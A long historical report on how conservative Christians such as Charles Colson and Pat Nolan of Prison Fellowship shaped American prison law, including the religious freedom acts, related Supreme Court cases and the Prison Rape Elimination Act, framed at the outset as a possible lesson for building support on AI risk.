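# Religious conservatives in American criminal justice reform, and what their record suggests for AI risk

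## Conservative Christians and American prisons: the background

Since the 1970s, some American evangelical and Catholic conservatives have campaigned on behalf of prisoners. They have asked for safer prisons, help after release and, more recently, shorter sentences. Conservatives had tended to see these as liberal causes. The campaigners made a religious case for them to people who had often voted for harsh sentencing laws, and contributed to several federal statutes. Their record is evidence on whether a moral and religious case can persuade conservatives to join a cause that others began, and whether one could do so for AI risk.

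AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Computer scientists and philosophers discussed this danger well before most churches did.

In this report, a religious conservative is a person or group whose conservative politics rest openly on religious belief. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion, the authority of the Bible and spreading the faith. A moral frame is a way of presenting an issue that ties it to a particular moral value. For example, calling a filthy prison an insult to human dignity uses a different moral frame from calling it unfair to poor defendants.

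### Prison growth and the evangelical part in it

By 2015 the United States held about 2.2 million people behind bars, roughly triple the number in the 1980s, according to The Marshall Project's *How the Right got Religion on Justice* (2015). The country had less than 5 percent of the world's population and nearly 25 percent of its prisoners. African Americans were nearly six times as likely as whites to be incarcerated. Both parties contributed to the increase. During a panic over drugs and urban crime, conservative legislators demanded tougher sentences, and liberals who feared looking weak went along. Thomas P. O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, helped push through the 1986 law that set mandatory sentences and severe penalties for crack cocaine. President Bill Clinton signed the 1994 crime bill, which set aside $9.7 billion for prisons.

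The historian Aaron Griffith argues that evangelicals played a part in this history. His book *God's Law and Order* (2020) begins with the 1920s, when evangelical preachers said crime came from rejecting God and offered conversion as the remedy. Billy Graham, the most famous American evangelist of the postwar decades, still preached this message in the 1950s, using juvenile delinquents as his example. In an interview for Word&Way's *How Law-and-Order Evangelicals Helped Shape Today's Criminal Justice System* (2020), Griffith said that Graham at this stage treated crime as a religious problem and did not address criminal justice.

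Graham changed his mind in the 1960s, when the civil rights protests and the uprisings in Watts, Newark and Detroit made him nervous. He began to speak of a need for law and order and grew more comfortable with Richard Nixon. David Wilkerson, a minister who had become famous for converting members of New York street gangs, also came to believe that heroin was the real problem in the cities and that tougher drug laws were the answer. The National Association of Evangelicals favored the death penalty. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, wrote regular columns on lawlessness for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today.

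Race was part of all this, though white evangelicals seldom talked about it directly. Griffith was surprised by how many of them thought of policing as a gift to Black neighborhoods. Tom Skinner, a Black evangelist and former gang member, told a student conference in 1970 that the police were an occupying force in those neighborhoods. He said law and order meant "all the order for us and all the law for them." Griffith quotes the speech in *God's Law and Order*, an interview on the history blog The Anxious Bench, and adds that white evangelicals found ways to limit Skinner's influence afterwards. For example, the Moody Bible Institute dropped his radio program.

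In his dissertation, *American Law and Gospel*, Griffith (2018) argues that evangelicals contributed to the growth of prisons by lobbying for tough policies and voting for the politicians who passed them. He says they also made those policies attractive to other citizens by presenting punishment as moderate, respectable and racially neutral. A review in Law & Liberty, *Did Evangelicals Shape America's Mass Incarceration?*, objects that his evidence consists mainly of sermons, speeches and publications by a small set of leaders. Sermons can affect who goes to prison only indirectly, through churchgoers, voters, legislators, police and prosecutors. Violent crime was also rising in the 1920s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, which could explain both what the preachers said and what the legislators did.

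The objection seems right about causes, but Griffith's account of where evangelicals stood is better supported. By the early 1970s most white evangelicals backed law-and-order politics, so anyone hoping to change conservative minds about prisons would have to persuade people who had recently argued for more prisons.

Yet evangelicals were also the Christians most likely to visit prisoners, which is the central paradox of Griffith's book. Prison ministries depend on good relations with correctional staff, who can keep them out. They also suited politicians who were tough on crime. As governor of California, Ronald Reagan wanted to spend less on social services while stepping up the fight against crime, and private ministries offered prisoners some of what the state would otherwise have had to supply. An architect of Reagan's crime policy was active in prison ministry. In *Share the Gospel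 with Prisoners. Then Apply It to the System*, a review of the book for Christianity Today, the historian Daniel K. Williams writes that Charles Colson, who founded the largest of the ministries, relied on a close alliance with law-and-order evangelicals, and even with politicians who had helped create the prisons that troubled him.

### Charles Colson and Prison Fellowship

Colson grew up in a working-class family in Winthrop, Massachusetts, served as a Marine officer and practiced law in Washington. He joined the White House staff in 1969 and became known as Nixon's "hatchet man." In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and Nixon told Colson to expose him by whatever means he liked. Colson started a smear campaign against Ellsberg while Ellsberg was facing trial. Colson later judged that such tactics had carried the White House across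 a "moral divide," according to Wendy Murray Zoba's 2001 profile of him in Christianity Today.

Colson resigned after the 1972 election, as the Watergate scandal grew. In August 1973 he visited a friend, Tom Phillips, who read to him about the sin of pride from C. S. Lewis's *Mere Christianity*. Colson drove off, then pulled over and wept. He dated his conversion from that summer, but few people in Washington believed it was sincere, and Christian Republicans avoided him. When a go-between telephoned Harold Hughes, a Democratic senator from Iowa known for his faith, Hughes cursed and hung up. He called back an hour later and agreed to meet Colson, and he later became Colson's ally.

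In 1974 Colson pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in the Ellsberg case and entered the federal prison camp at Maxwell, Alabama. He served seven months of a one- to three-year sentence, according to a biography by the Acton Institute, a think tank that combines religion and free-market economics; Zoba says he served eight. In prison, he gave other prisoners legal help, prayed with them and led Bible studies.

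*I Was in Prison and You Visited Me* (2024) is the fullest account of what Colson did next. It was written by Pat Nolan, who later ran the ministry's lobbying arm, and Lawrence Stirling, a retired California judge, both insiders and plainly admirers. By their account, Colson and Hughes went to see Norman Carlson, the director of the federal prison system, and asked him to let small groups of inmates come to Washington on furlough to study Christianity, then return to their prisons and start prayer groups. Colson told Carlson that his prisons were failing, that in some places 80 percent of those released went back to crime, and that only Jesus Christ could remake such lives. Carlson agreed to the request at that meeting.

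His readiness is understandable, because corrections officials were losing faith in compulsory rehabilitation and had begun to look for programs that inmates would choose and outsiders would help run. *The Origin and Development of Prison Fellowship International* (2017), a history of the sister organization that Colson founded in 1979, lists a general crisis in thinking about punishment among the reasons the ministry spread to other countries. Colson had related doubts, saying that most prisoners trust nobody who draws a government salary.

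The first seminars took place in 1975. Wheaton College, which keeps Prison Fellowship's archive, dates the organization's formal founding to August 1976. Many wardens disliked the furloughs, and chaplains feared for their jobs. The warden at Oxford, Wisconsin, refused to let his inmates travel and challenged the group to hold its course inside his prison. Colson accepted the challenge rather than go over the warden's head to Carlson. The course went well, and Prison Fellowship began to offer it in other federal prisons and later in state prisons, which held about seven times as many people as federal ones. The expansion required thousands of volunteers. Many came forward after reading Colson's best-selling memoir, *Born Again*, and he recruited more on speaking tours of churches, chambers of commerce and prayer breakfasts.

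At first the ministry focused almost entirely on evangelism. It turned to politics after Colson visited the state penitentiary at Walla Walla, Washington, in 1979. After a guard there died of stab wounds, the warden had locked down the prison and kept the 230 men of one housing unit outdoors in the yard for more than six weeks of summer heat. He held the other prisoners four to a cell built for two for over a hundred days. Once a week guards let them out to shower and beat them as they ran down the corridor. State investigators later confirmed the beatings, and five officers lost their jobs. Prison officials tried to stop Colson from coming because they could not guarantee his safety, but he insisted. An inmate there asked him to tell the outside world what had happened.

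The next day Colson spoke at the state legislature's prayer breakfast. "I'm in favor of punishment," he said, "but not a punishment that makes a person worse." Someone asked whether he would help the state reform its prisons, and he said yes. He explained afterwards that prisoners would not believe a ministry cared about them if it preached to them but ignored their living conditions.

Colson hired Daniel Van Ness, a young lawyer who had been defending residents of a Chicago public housing project, to work out which reforms to seek. Van Ness helped several states set up task forces of volunteer experts. In 1983 the board of Prison Fellowship turned this work into a separate corporation, Justice Fellowship, to press for changes in the law. According to Nolan and Stirling, its program included probation reform, voting rights for people with felony convictions, sentences in proportion to the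 harm done, and community service in place of prison for nonviolent offenders.

Colson was a conservative, though little in that list was. The Acton Institute credits his standing on the right with bringing conservative legislators to support reforms that had looked liberal. Griffith points out that evangelicals who distrusted the state did not count police and prisons as big government. Colson appealed to that distrust, telling them that overcrowding, cruelty and unfairness in prisons were exactly what big government produces. It is hard to know how much this argument moved his listeners and how much the Gospel did, because he presented the two together.

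According to Williams in Christianity Today, Griffith faults Colson for being unwilling to challenge his law-and-order allies in politics or in the churches. Colson saw more wrong with the prisons than most evangelicals did, but like them he thought about crime in terms of individual sinners and treated the law as colorblind, which made it hard for him to say much about who was being locked up and why. Later in his career he defended "broken windows" policing, the strict enforcement of laws against minor disorder.

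### Pat Nolan and the volunteer network

Colson was too busy with the ministry to give Justice Fellowship much attention, and by the mid-1990s it was languishing. Pat Nolan, the devout Catholic who revived it, had been a more ordinary law-and-order politician who led the Republicans in the California State Assembly. He wanted to bring back the death penalty and thought the rule against using illegally obtained evidence had become a loophole for the guilty. He attacked a colleague for proposing workers' compensation for inmates injured in prison labor programs. He was also a leading sponsor of California's prison-building boom, which produced prisons including Pelican Bay, a "supermax" where the state keeps prisoners in long-term solitary confinement.

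In the 1980s the FBI investigated corruption in the California legislature. Agents posed as the owners of a shrimp-processing company and offered money to lawmakers who would help them get a state loan guarantee. In June 1988 Nolan met one of them in a bugged hotel suite and left with two checks for $5,000 each. One was made out to a Republican campaign committee, and he filled in the name of a party fund on the other, which was blank. Nolan has always maintained that he backed the loan for the sake of the jobs and took the contributions as any politician would. Prosecutors charged him in 1993 with racketeering, extortion and other crimes. He risked staying in prison until his small children were in their twenties, so he pleaded guilty to one count of racketeering in return for a sentence of 33 months.

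He served 25 months in two low-security prisons, according to The Marshall Project. According to the biographical note to his article with Stirling, he spent 29 months in federal custody and later received a full presidential pardon. He had trusted the FBI and the prosecutors, but the experience convinced him that they cared more about a conviction than about the truth. He had also assumed that prisons did what they could to prepare people for release. "But they were just warehousing them," he said. Guards would tell departing prisoners that they expected to see them again in a few months.

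Nolan remained a conservative. While still an inmate, he published an attack on the 1994 crime bill in which he asked conservatives why they expected prison bureaucracies to be less greedy than the tax authorities. The next year, he used his telephone privileges to lobby Republicans in Congress for equal penalties for crack and powder cocaine. By his own count, he won the support of 34 House members, then lost half of them when Clinton's attorney general backed the harsher crack sentences.

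Mutual Republican friends told Colson about Nolan, who was equally at ease talking about God and dealing with politicians. Shortly before Nolan's release in 1996, Colson offered him the job of running Justice Fellowship, which meant moving to Washington. Colson had originally planned to build a grassroots campaign from nothing, but Nolan saw that he already had one in the 50,000 Prison Fellowship volunteers and a couple of hundred thousand donors.

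Few lobbies for prisoners can have had volunteers like Prison Fellowship's. They were churchgoers, many of them presumably conservative voters, who had been inside prisons and knew inmates by name. Griffith argues in his dissertation that soul-saving, which scholars often dismiss as a distraction from politics, showed some conservative Protestants how prisoners lived and led them into reform work. In 2001, according to Zoba's profile, more than 150,000 inmates were attending Prison Fellowship's Bible studies and 27,000 had pen pals through it. But the organization's growth had fallen well short of its budget, and within a few months it closed 20 offices, cut 100 positions and took Justice Fellowship back into the parent ministry.

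Nolan first called on the volunteers in 1996, over prisoners' right to worship. Later campaigns sought to end prison rape, to help prisoners after release, and eventually to shorten federal sentences.

### What the beliefs asked for in law

The argument rested on three beliefs, each of which leads to rather different demands. The most basic, from the first chapter of Genesis, is that human beings are made in the image of God. Christians take this to mean that every person reflects God and so has a dignity that cannot be lost. Prison Fellowship's volunteers told inmates that God had made them in his image and loved them whatever they had done. On this view, a court can take away a murderer's liberty, but his sentence does not include beatings, rape or a cell full of sewage, and officials who permit these wrong a person of great worth. The belief therefore leads to demands for decent conditions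 and protection from violence. Nolan has said of conservative reformers that "it's human dignity that really motivates us," although falling crime and the cost of prisons surely made it easier for politicians to agree.

Redemption is the belief that God can forgive a wrongdoer and change him. While the image of God limits how the state may treat any prisoner, whatever he is like, redemption concerns what he may become. It therefore supports classes and mentors in prison, help with work and housing afterwards, and fewer legal penalties for people who have served their time. Colson once applied it to the death penalty, telling the Southern Baptist Convention in 1979 that an execution ends all chance of conversion, and that Baptists who believed in saving the lost should therefore oppose capital punishment. Justice Fellowship also asked for voting rights for former prisoners, which fit the same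 belief but conflicted with party interest. Nolan told the Marshall Project that most Republicans pictured hordes of criminals on their way to vote for Democrats.

Restorative justice treats crime as harm to be repaired among offender, victim and community, and not only as an offense to be punished. Van Ness came to it by asking why everyone in a criminal case seemed dissatisfied, including prosecutors and victims as well as the accused. He noticed that the title of a case names the state and the defendant but not the victim. In *Crime and Its Victims* (1986), he proposed that courts give victims a voice and that offenders make amends to them. Justice Fellowship based its call for sentences in proportion to harm on this idea. The idea is also a reason to keep nonviolent offenders out of prison, since a man with a job is better able to repay what he took. Restorative justice still included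 punishment, and the Wheaton archive describes it as a concern for the victim's welfare alongside the punishment and rehabilitation of the offender. Nolan and Stirling complain that groups opposed to prisons altogether have since taken over the term, making legislators harder to persuade.

None of these steps is necessary, and Christians have also used the same premises to justify retribution. Genesis says that people are made in God's image, and a few chapters later it gives this as the reason for putting murderers to death, because to kill a person is to destroy something made like God. The Old Testament idea of God's image can therefore support either view of punishment. This makes the division too neat in *God's Law And Order* (Schultz, 2022), another review of Griffith's book, which connects one view with the Old Testament's "an eye for an eye" and the other with the New Testament's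 forgiveness. Belief in redemption can also lead people to leave prisons as they are. Williams notes that many evangelicals saw prison as the place where sinners received their due and were then ready to hear the Gospel, and a person who thinks this has little reason to ask whether the sentence was fair. *Reconceiving Christianity and the Modern Prison* (2024) places the fault in evangelical theology itself and finds several of its tenets compatible with eugenic thinking.

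Retribution can be used to argue for shorter sentences as well as longer ones. Griffith mentions that an essay by C. S. Lewis on punishment helped Colson see how oppressive state "rehabilitation" could be. Lewis argued that a punishment tied to what someone deserves comes to an end, whereas treatment can go on for as long as the experts think it necessary.

Conservative Christians' shared beliefs did not lead them to agree on the death penalty. Griffith said in Juicy Ecumenism's interview *God's Law & Order* (2020) that evangelicals were much more likely to support it than other Christians or Americans in general. Colson had argued against it because the dead cannot convert, but he endorsed it in the early 1990s. Nolan entered politics wanting to restore it and came to oppose it, partly because courts had exonerated people on death row. In 2015 the death penalty still divided the right, and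 the conservatives and liberals working together on prisons had left it off their common agenda.

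## The campaign for prisoners' right to worship

Religious conservatives entered federal prison policy through religious freedom, a cause they already cared about. Prison Fellowship also had a practical stake, since prison rules could limit which inmates its volunteers met. On a visit to a large penitentiary, Colson was surprised to find the auditorium half empty. The warden explained that only Protestants could come because Colson was a Baptist. Inmates there had to register under one religion and could attend only its services. "Under such rules, evangelism is impossible," Colson complained in *Lockdown on Liberty*, a June 1997 BreakPoint commentary.

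### The 1993 Act and the attempt to leave prisoners out

Two Supreme Court decisions had made such rules harder to challenge. Courts had let prisons restrict worship only for the most important reasons until O'Lone v. Estate of Shabazz (1987), when the Supreme Court adopted a much weaker standard. Prison Legal News' *Religious Freedom Restoration Act Passed* explains that a restriction now had only to be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose of the prison. Then, in Employment Division v. Smith (1990), the Court let Oregon deny unemployment benefits to two men who had lost their jobs for using peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in Native American Church ceremonies. It held that a state need not make religious exceptions to a reasonable law that applies to everyone.

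Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which restored a stricter test. Prison Fellowship backed it, along with the National Association of Evangelicals, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the liberal group People for the American Way. Some anti-abortion groups held back at first because they feared the bill would expand abortion rights, according to Christianity Today's *Congress* (1993). They had dropped their objections by the spring of 1993, and the House passed the bill in May without dissent. The bill then stalled in the Senate all summer over how it would apply to prisons.

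State attorneys general had asked for changes. Daniel Lungren of California warned that prison administrators would be unable to refuse inmates who demanded satanic ritual objects, conjugal visits, or chateaubriand and sherry. Frankie Sue Del Papa of Nevada expected more hearings, costing up to $10,000 a day. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, proposed an amendment to exempt prisons from the Act. Rick Templeton, who then ran Justice Fellowship, called this "gerrymandering who you are going to give religious freedom to."

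The Senate debated the amendment on October 27 (Congressional Record, 1993). Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, spoke for the people who ran prisons. The corrections directors of all 50 states wanted the exemption, as did the sheriffs' association, the union representing prison guards, and Norman Carlson, the former federal prisons director who had approved Colson's first seminars. Simpson argued that judges could dismiss a frivolous claim quickly under the weaker standard but would need full hearings under the stricter one. He cited an inmate who boasted of filing nearly a thousand lawsuits.

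Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat and former state attorney general, replied that courts had applied the stricter test before 1987 and that the prisoners demanding steak or marijuana had lost. Religious claims made up only about 2 percent of prisoners' lawsuits, he said, and that share had stayed the same after the standard changed. The weaker standard had allowed officials to deny Episcopalian prisoners a small amount of communion wine. Twelve state attorneys general and the District of Columbia's chief lawyer also opposed the amendment, so law enforcement was divided.

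Senator Dan Coats, an Indiana Republican, put a letter from Colson into the record. Colson argued that religion could help rehabilitate offenders and that prisons depended on volunteers to provide it. He added that if Congress could exempt prisoners, it could later exempt students or anyone else whose religion was inconvenient. He also wrote that "God didn't create second-class children." The Senate rejected the amendment by 58 votes to 41 and then passed the Act 97 to 3, according to JTA's *Jews Hail U.S. Senate Vote to Enhance Religious Freedom*.

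*Justice Fellowship Remembers Chuck Colson* (Sanders 2012), a later tribute, puts the organization at the forefront of the lobbying for the Act. That is Prison Fellowship's assessment of itself, and many other groups were lobbying too. But senators did at least use Colson's arguments in the debate on the day of the vote.

### The test, applied to a kosher meal

*Religious Freedom Restoration Act (1993)*, by Brownstein and Rogers, reproduces the statute's three-part test. The government may not substantially burden a person's religious exercise unless the burden furthers a compelling governmental interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. For example, if a warden's refusal to provide kosher meals substantially burdened an Orthodox Jewish prisoner's religious exercise, the refusal would have to meet both of those conditions.

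The prisoner has to show a substantial burden, which should be easy because he must either break a religious law every day or go without much of his food. The warden cannot defend the menu by saying that everyone gets it, because the Act also covers rules that apply to everyone. A court could still reject the claim if it found that the prisoner did not really hold the belief and only wanted better food.

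The prison must then show that the refusal serves a compelling interest. Safety and discipline qualify, but the warden has to explain how providing a kosher meal would threaten them. Inconvenience would not be enough. Preventing drug smuggling in food parcels from outside would be a serious interest.

The warden must also show that no less restrictive measure would protect the prison's interest. Guards could inspect the parcels, or the prison could buy sealed kosher meals from a supplier it trusts. Unless the warden can explain why neither would work, the prisoner should win. Under the O'Lone standard, the warden might have needed to show only that his refusal was reasonably related to running an orderly or economical kitchen.

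The senators disagreed about how much weight courts should give to cost at this stage. Simpson said that courts did not have to consider what the alternatives cost, and that a judge could therefore make a state hire a hundred more guards. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, said that courts had always taken prison budgets into account and would continue to.

### The fight of 1996

Reid tried again in July 1995, when he and Nevada's other senator, Richard Bryan, introduced the U.S. Senate bill *S. 1093* (1995). It would have removed everyone in a federal, state or local prison, including privately run prisons, from the Act's protection. This is probably the bill Pat Nolan fought in 1996 as the new head of Justice Fellowship, though he does not give a bill number.

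Nolan's descriptions make Reid's proposal sound broader than S. 1093. Nolan and Stirling write that Reid wanted to exclude prisoners from the protections of the First Amendment, which an ordinary statute cannot do. Under S. 1093, prisoners would have kept their constitutional rights as the Supreme Court had narrowed them. The Marshall Project, relying on Nolan, describes the proposal as a limit on prisoners' First Amendment lawsuits. Congress did restrict prisoners' lawsuits in general, but through a separate law, the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, which Reid also supported.

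According to Nolan, he and Colson asked their volunteers, donors and friendly churches to write to Congress and raise the issue at town-hall meetings. Justice Fellowship then delivered piles of letters to every congressional office. Nolan also arranged a press conference in front of the Capitol, where John Ashcroft, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts, joined hands and defended prisoners' access to worship. Nolan says Reid saw that he could not win and abandoned the proposal.

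Reports from the time do not match this ending. Reid told the Senate on September 27, 1996, that he would take up the exemption again the next year, according to the Congressional Record's *Abuse in Prisons of the Religious Freedom Restoration Act* (1996). Religion News Service (1997) reported that Justice Fellowship was still fighting him in May 1997, when it brought petitions with 30,000 signatures to Capitol Hill and Colson spoke on the Capitol steps with Coats beside him. The exemption never became law, so the campaigners got what they wanted. But the claim that their letters defeated it comes largely from Nolan, who may have combined several rounds of a longer fight into one.

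Reid could point to a real scandal. Drug smugglers posing as members of the Moorish Science Temple, a religion with many followers in prisons, had brought cocaine and prostitutes into the District of Columbia's prison complex at Lorton, Virginia. Officials there blamed the 1993 Act for lax searches, and said the visitors had intimidated guards by threatening to sue. Yet Lorton had admitted outsiders to services if they filled out a card, and did not check that they belonged to the church. Federal prisons had to obey the same Act, but a spokesman said they ran criminal background checks on religious visitors. The scandal is therefore better evidence of poor security at Lorton than of a defect in the law.

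The figures on nuisance suits were also weaker than they seemed. Reid's spokeswoman estimated that prisoners using the Act had brought 40 percent of Nevada's civil cases in 1993. This cannot be right, because the Senate did not pass the Act until late October of that year. In his 1996 speech, Reid had said that federal courts in Nevada spent 40 percent of their time on all kinds of prisoner litigation. Deborah Phillips of Justice Fellowship counted 50 reported cases under the Act nationwide in two years.

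Some officials objected to the idea that they owed prisoners organized worship. Martin Horn, who ran Pennsylvania's prisons, told Colson that a prisoner could pray alone in his cell and that this was all the religious freedom Horn had to provide. Colson replied that Christians worship together. The chaplain at San Quentin, a Catholic priest, saw merit on both sides and wondered how the prison would cope if each of its 400 death row inmates asked for a different kind of chaplain.

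Colson had both principled and self-interested reasons to support the campaign. A law that let Catholics and Muslims come to hear a Baptist would help him make converts. It would also protect people whose beliefs he disliked. Colson (1997) wrote in a newspaper column that he had little use for witches and warlocks, but would rather protect their rights than see all inmates lose theirs. He also feared that a government allowed to pick among religions in prison would do so outside. Because he did not have to choose between his ministry and his principles, we cannot tell from the campaign how hard evangelicals would have worked for prisoners with nothing to gain themselves.

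According to Nolan and Stirling, members of Congress who had known little about Prison Fellowship learned about its work and its other proposals through the fight, and dozens from both parties became supporters. Some later sponsored its bills.

### Boerne, the 2000 Act and Cutter

In June 1997, the Supreme Court freed state prisons from the 1993 Act (RFRA), which was much of what Reid had sought. The case, City of Boerne v. Flores, arose when a Texas city used its historic preservation laws to stop a Catholic parish from renovating its 74-year-old church. The Court held that Congress had exceeded its power to enforce constitutional rights when it applied the Act to the states. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote, "It is this court's precedent, not RFRA, which must control," as quoted in Christianity Today's *RFRA Coalition Frays in Wake of Ruling* (1997).

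The Act still bound the federal government, but most prisoners were in state prisons. Just before the decision, Colson had told his BreakPoint audience that he hoped Congress would refuse to acknowledge a ruling against the Act. Congress instead looked for another source of authority. A broad replacement bill stalled in the Senate, so the sponsors settled for a narrower one, the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000. It covers land-use rules, such as those that had blocked the parish in Boerne, and the treatment of people in prisons and similar institutions.

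The 2000 Act rests mainly on Congress's power to spend money, so a state prison system that accepts federal funds must also accept the three-part test. Prison Fellowship and the conservative Family Research Council again joined the ACLU, along with Catholic, Jewish and mainline Protestant groups, according to Christianity Today's *President Signs Religious-Liberty Bill* (2000). Hatch and Edward Kennedy led the effort in the Senate. In the Congressional Record, Hatch thanked Reid, who had strong concerns about the bill, for helping to pass it.

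By then, federal prisons had worked under the strict test since 1993, so there was better evidence on the old objections. Kennedy argued in a statement published by the ACLU that the prisons' experience had disproved predictions of a flood of frivolous lawsuits. Christianity Today (2000) quoted Nolan welcoming the protection of "prisoners' access to these life-changing religious programs." Prison Legal News' *Federal Religious Freedom Law Passed* credited mainstream religious groups with much of the lobbying and predicted that prisoners from minority religions would benefit most.

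The important court cases support this. In Cutter v. Wilkinson (2005), Ohio prisoners, including a Satanist and followers of Wicca and Asatru (a revival of Norse religion), said officials had denied them services and religious objects. Ohio argued that the 2000 Act unconstitutionally favored religion. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that prisoners cannot worship without the government's permission, so the Act only relieves a burden the government creates. She added that courts should defer to prison officials' experience on security, which partly answered Simpson's objection. In 2015, the Court ruled under the Act that Arkansas had to let a Muslim prisoner grow a short beard.

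### Landor and the limits of the right

Damon Landor, a Rastafarian, had not cut his hair for about 20 years because of a vow. Two Louisiana prisons respected the vow. Shortly before his release, the state moved him to a third, where he gave a guard a copy of a federal appeals court decision that allowed Rastafarian prisoners to keep their hair. By his account, guards threw the copy away, handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head.

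His lawsuit raised the question of what remedy a court can give a prisoner after officials have broken the law. He was already free, so a judge could no longer order the prison to leave his hair alone. He also could not collect damages from Louisiana, because states are generally immune from such claims. He therefore sued the officials personally. The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2025 and ruled against him, 6 to 3, on June 23, 2026.

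The Court's reasoning was based on how Congress had worked around Boerne. As the Congressional Research Service's *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026) explains, the Court treats a law based on federal spending as something like a contract. Louisiana had agreed to the terms when it took the money, but its employees had not, so Landor could not hold them personally liable. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the "appropriate relief" the Act allows against officials should include damages. In 2020, the Court had interpreted nearly the same words in the 1993 Act to let people sue federal officials for damages.

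The decision does not change the three-part test. A prisoner still in custody can ask a court to order kosher meals, but if officials release or transfer him first, he may have no remedy. Landor's lawyer had warned the justices that without damages officials "can treat the law like garbage," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Louisiana condemned what the guards had done and said it had changed its grooming policy. BJC, the Baptist group that had helped to pass the 2000 Act, said in *Supreme Court limits religious freedom* (2026) that the ruling weakened prisoners' ability to seek justice.

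Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority. Here the justices' view of federal power over the states worked against a religious claimant, much as Simpson's complaint about unfunded federal mandates had in 1993. Congress could still provide a remedy, for example by requiring states to obtain their officers' consent to such lawsuits before accepting federal prison money.

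## The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003

Prison Fellowship next campaigned against prison rape, which Pat Nolan described to The Marshall Project as "a secular issue, but with moral overtones." Unlike the fight over worship, this campaign would not help the group's volunteers reach more inmates, so it is a better test of whether religious conservatives would work for prisoners when their ministry had little to gain.

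### How the coalition formed

Keith DeBlasio entered the federal prison in Milan, Michigan, in 1996 to serve five years for passing forged cashier's checks. His cellmate, a gang leader, threatened to stab him to death unless he submitted to sex, and raped him 20 to 30 times. DeBlasio said his dormitory had one officer for every 150 inmates, and that nobody could see what happened upstairs when the officer went downstairs. He left prison in 2001 with HIV, according to Christianity Today's *Violated Felons* (2003).

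Prisoners already had some constitutional protection from rape. In Farmer v. Brennan (1994), the case of a transgender woman in a men's prison, the Supreme Court held that officials who are deliberately indifferent to prison rape inflict cruel and unusual punishment. But much of the public seemed resigned to prison rape. *The Passage and Implementation of the Prison Rape Elimination Act* (Jenness and Smyth, 2011) cites a 1994 newspaper poll in which half the respondents agreed that society accepts it as part of the price criminals pay. In 2001 California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, joked that he would like to escort the former head of Enron to a cell with a tattooed man who would call him "honey."

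That same year, Human Rights Watch published *No Escape*, a report on the rape of male prisoners that printed letters from victims. One man, in prison for his third drunk-driving offense, wrote that an officer had advised him to find an inmate he was willing to have sex with, for protection from the others. Stop Prisoner Rape, a survivors' organization now called Just Detention International, was also campaigning against prison rape.

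The idea for a federal law came from Michael Horowitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, in early 2001. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, sponsored the House bill, and Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, sponsored the Senate bill. Edward Kennedy, who had supported Prison Fellowship's position on prisoners' worship, was one of the main architects of the Senate bill.

Nolan wanted Prison Fellowship's supporters to join the campaign. The firm that handled Colson's direct-mail fundraising "didn't want to touch the issue," he said, because it expected the subject to make people uncomfortable and put them off. The volunteers, who had met the people at risk, agreed to rally conservative support anyway. The firm may have been right about donors, many of whom would have known prisoners only through the mail.

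More than 35 nonprofit organizations eventually endorsed the bill. Religious supporters included the National Association of Evangelicals, the Southern Baptist Convention, the Christian Coalition and the Salvation Army. Amnesty International, Physicians for Human Rights, the NAACP and George Soros's foundation also supported it. The human rights and survivors' groups had testimony that was hard to dismiss, while the evangelicals had churchgoers whom Republican legislators wanted to please and leaders who were hard to call soft on crime.

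Sanders gives Justice Fellowship a leading part in the lobbying for this law too, and this time the claim has independent support. Jenness and Smyth, sociologists with no connection to the ministry, call its backing "arguably the most significant catalyst" for the Act. Still, Prison Fellowship was one of several groups already concerned about prison rape, and it backed a bill that Horowitz had conceived.

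### The argument from dignity

Colson and Nolan testified for the bill before the House Judiciary Committee in 2003. Colson mainly argued that whatever crime a man has committed, "no part of his sentence should include being sexually assaulted," exposed to AIDS or hepatitis C, or degraded. A legislator could accept this argument while believing that every prison sentence in the country was fair or too short.

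Colson spoke more bluntly to Christian audiences. In an essay written soon after the invasion of Iraq, he described Saddam Hussein's torture chambers and then said that Americans who abhorred them tolerated widespread rape in their own prisons. He reminded readers that Jesus had included prisoners among "the least of these," the people his followers must care for. He said they should act because ending prison rape was "the human and Christian thing to do," not because they feared that released inmates might one day victimize them.

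Mark Earley, then president of Prison Fellowship, linked the bill to another conservative cause by saying that anyone concerned about the sanctity of human life would be concerned about prison rape. Wolf invoked William Wilberforce, the English evangelical who campaigned against the slave trade. These comparisons let conservatives see the bill as part of their own tradition, although liberal groups also supported it.

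Evangelicals' religious views on sex may also have drawn them to the subject. Jenness and Smyth find their involvement partly predictable, because evangelicals have long wanted to control sexual behavior. People with that motive could find rape in men's prisons especially offensive without having much sympathy for prisoners. But Colson's own statements were about the victims' suffering and degradation, and the duty to protect them.

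Supporters of the law could also make practical arguments. In 2010, when campaigners were trying to get the law carried out, the National Association of Evangelicals suggested that the reforms would reduce repeat offending and save money. It is therefore impossible to say how many votes the moral case won by itself.

### What the bill left out

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on July 21, 2003, and the House did the same four days later. President George W. Bush signed it on September 4. Jenness and Smyth were surprised that Congress moved so fast, given the public's indifference and a budget strained by war and tax cuts. The bill provided $40 million in grants to prevent rape, $15 million to train prison staff and $5 million for a national commission.

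The Act also required less than it could have. It created no new crime and gave prisoners no new right to sue. Prisons could still put two men in a cell or house them in large dormitories, although some researchers blamed these arrangements for an apparent increase in rape. The Act did not change sentencing either, so coalition members did not have to agree on how many people should be in prison.

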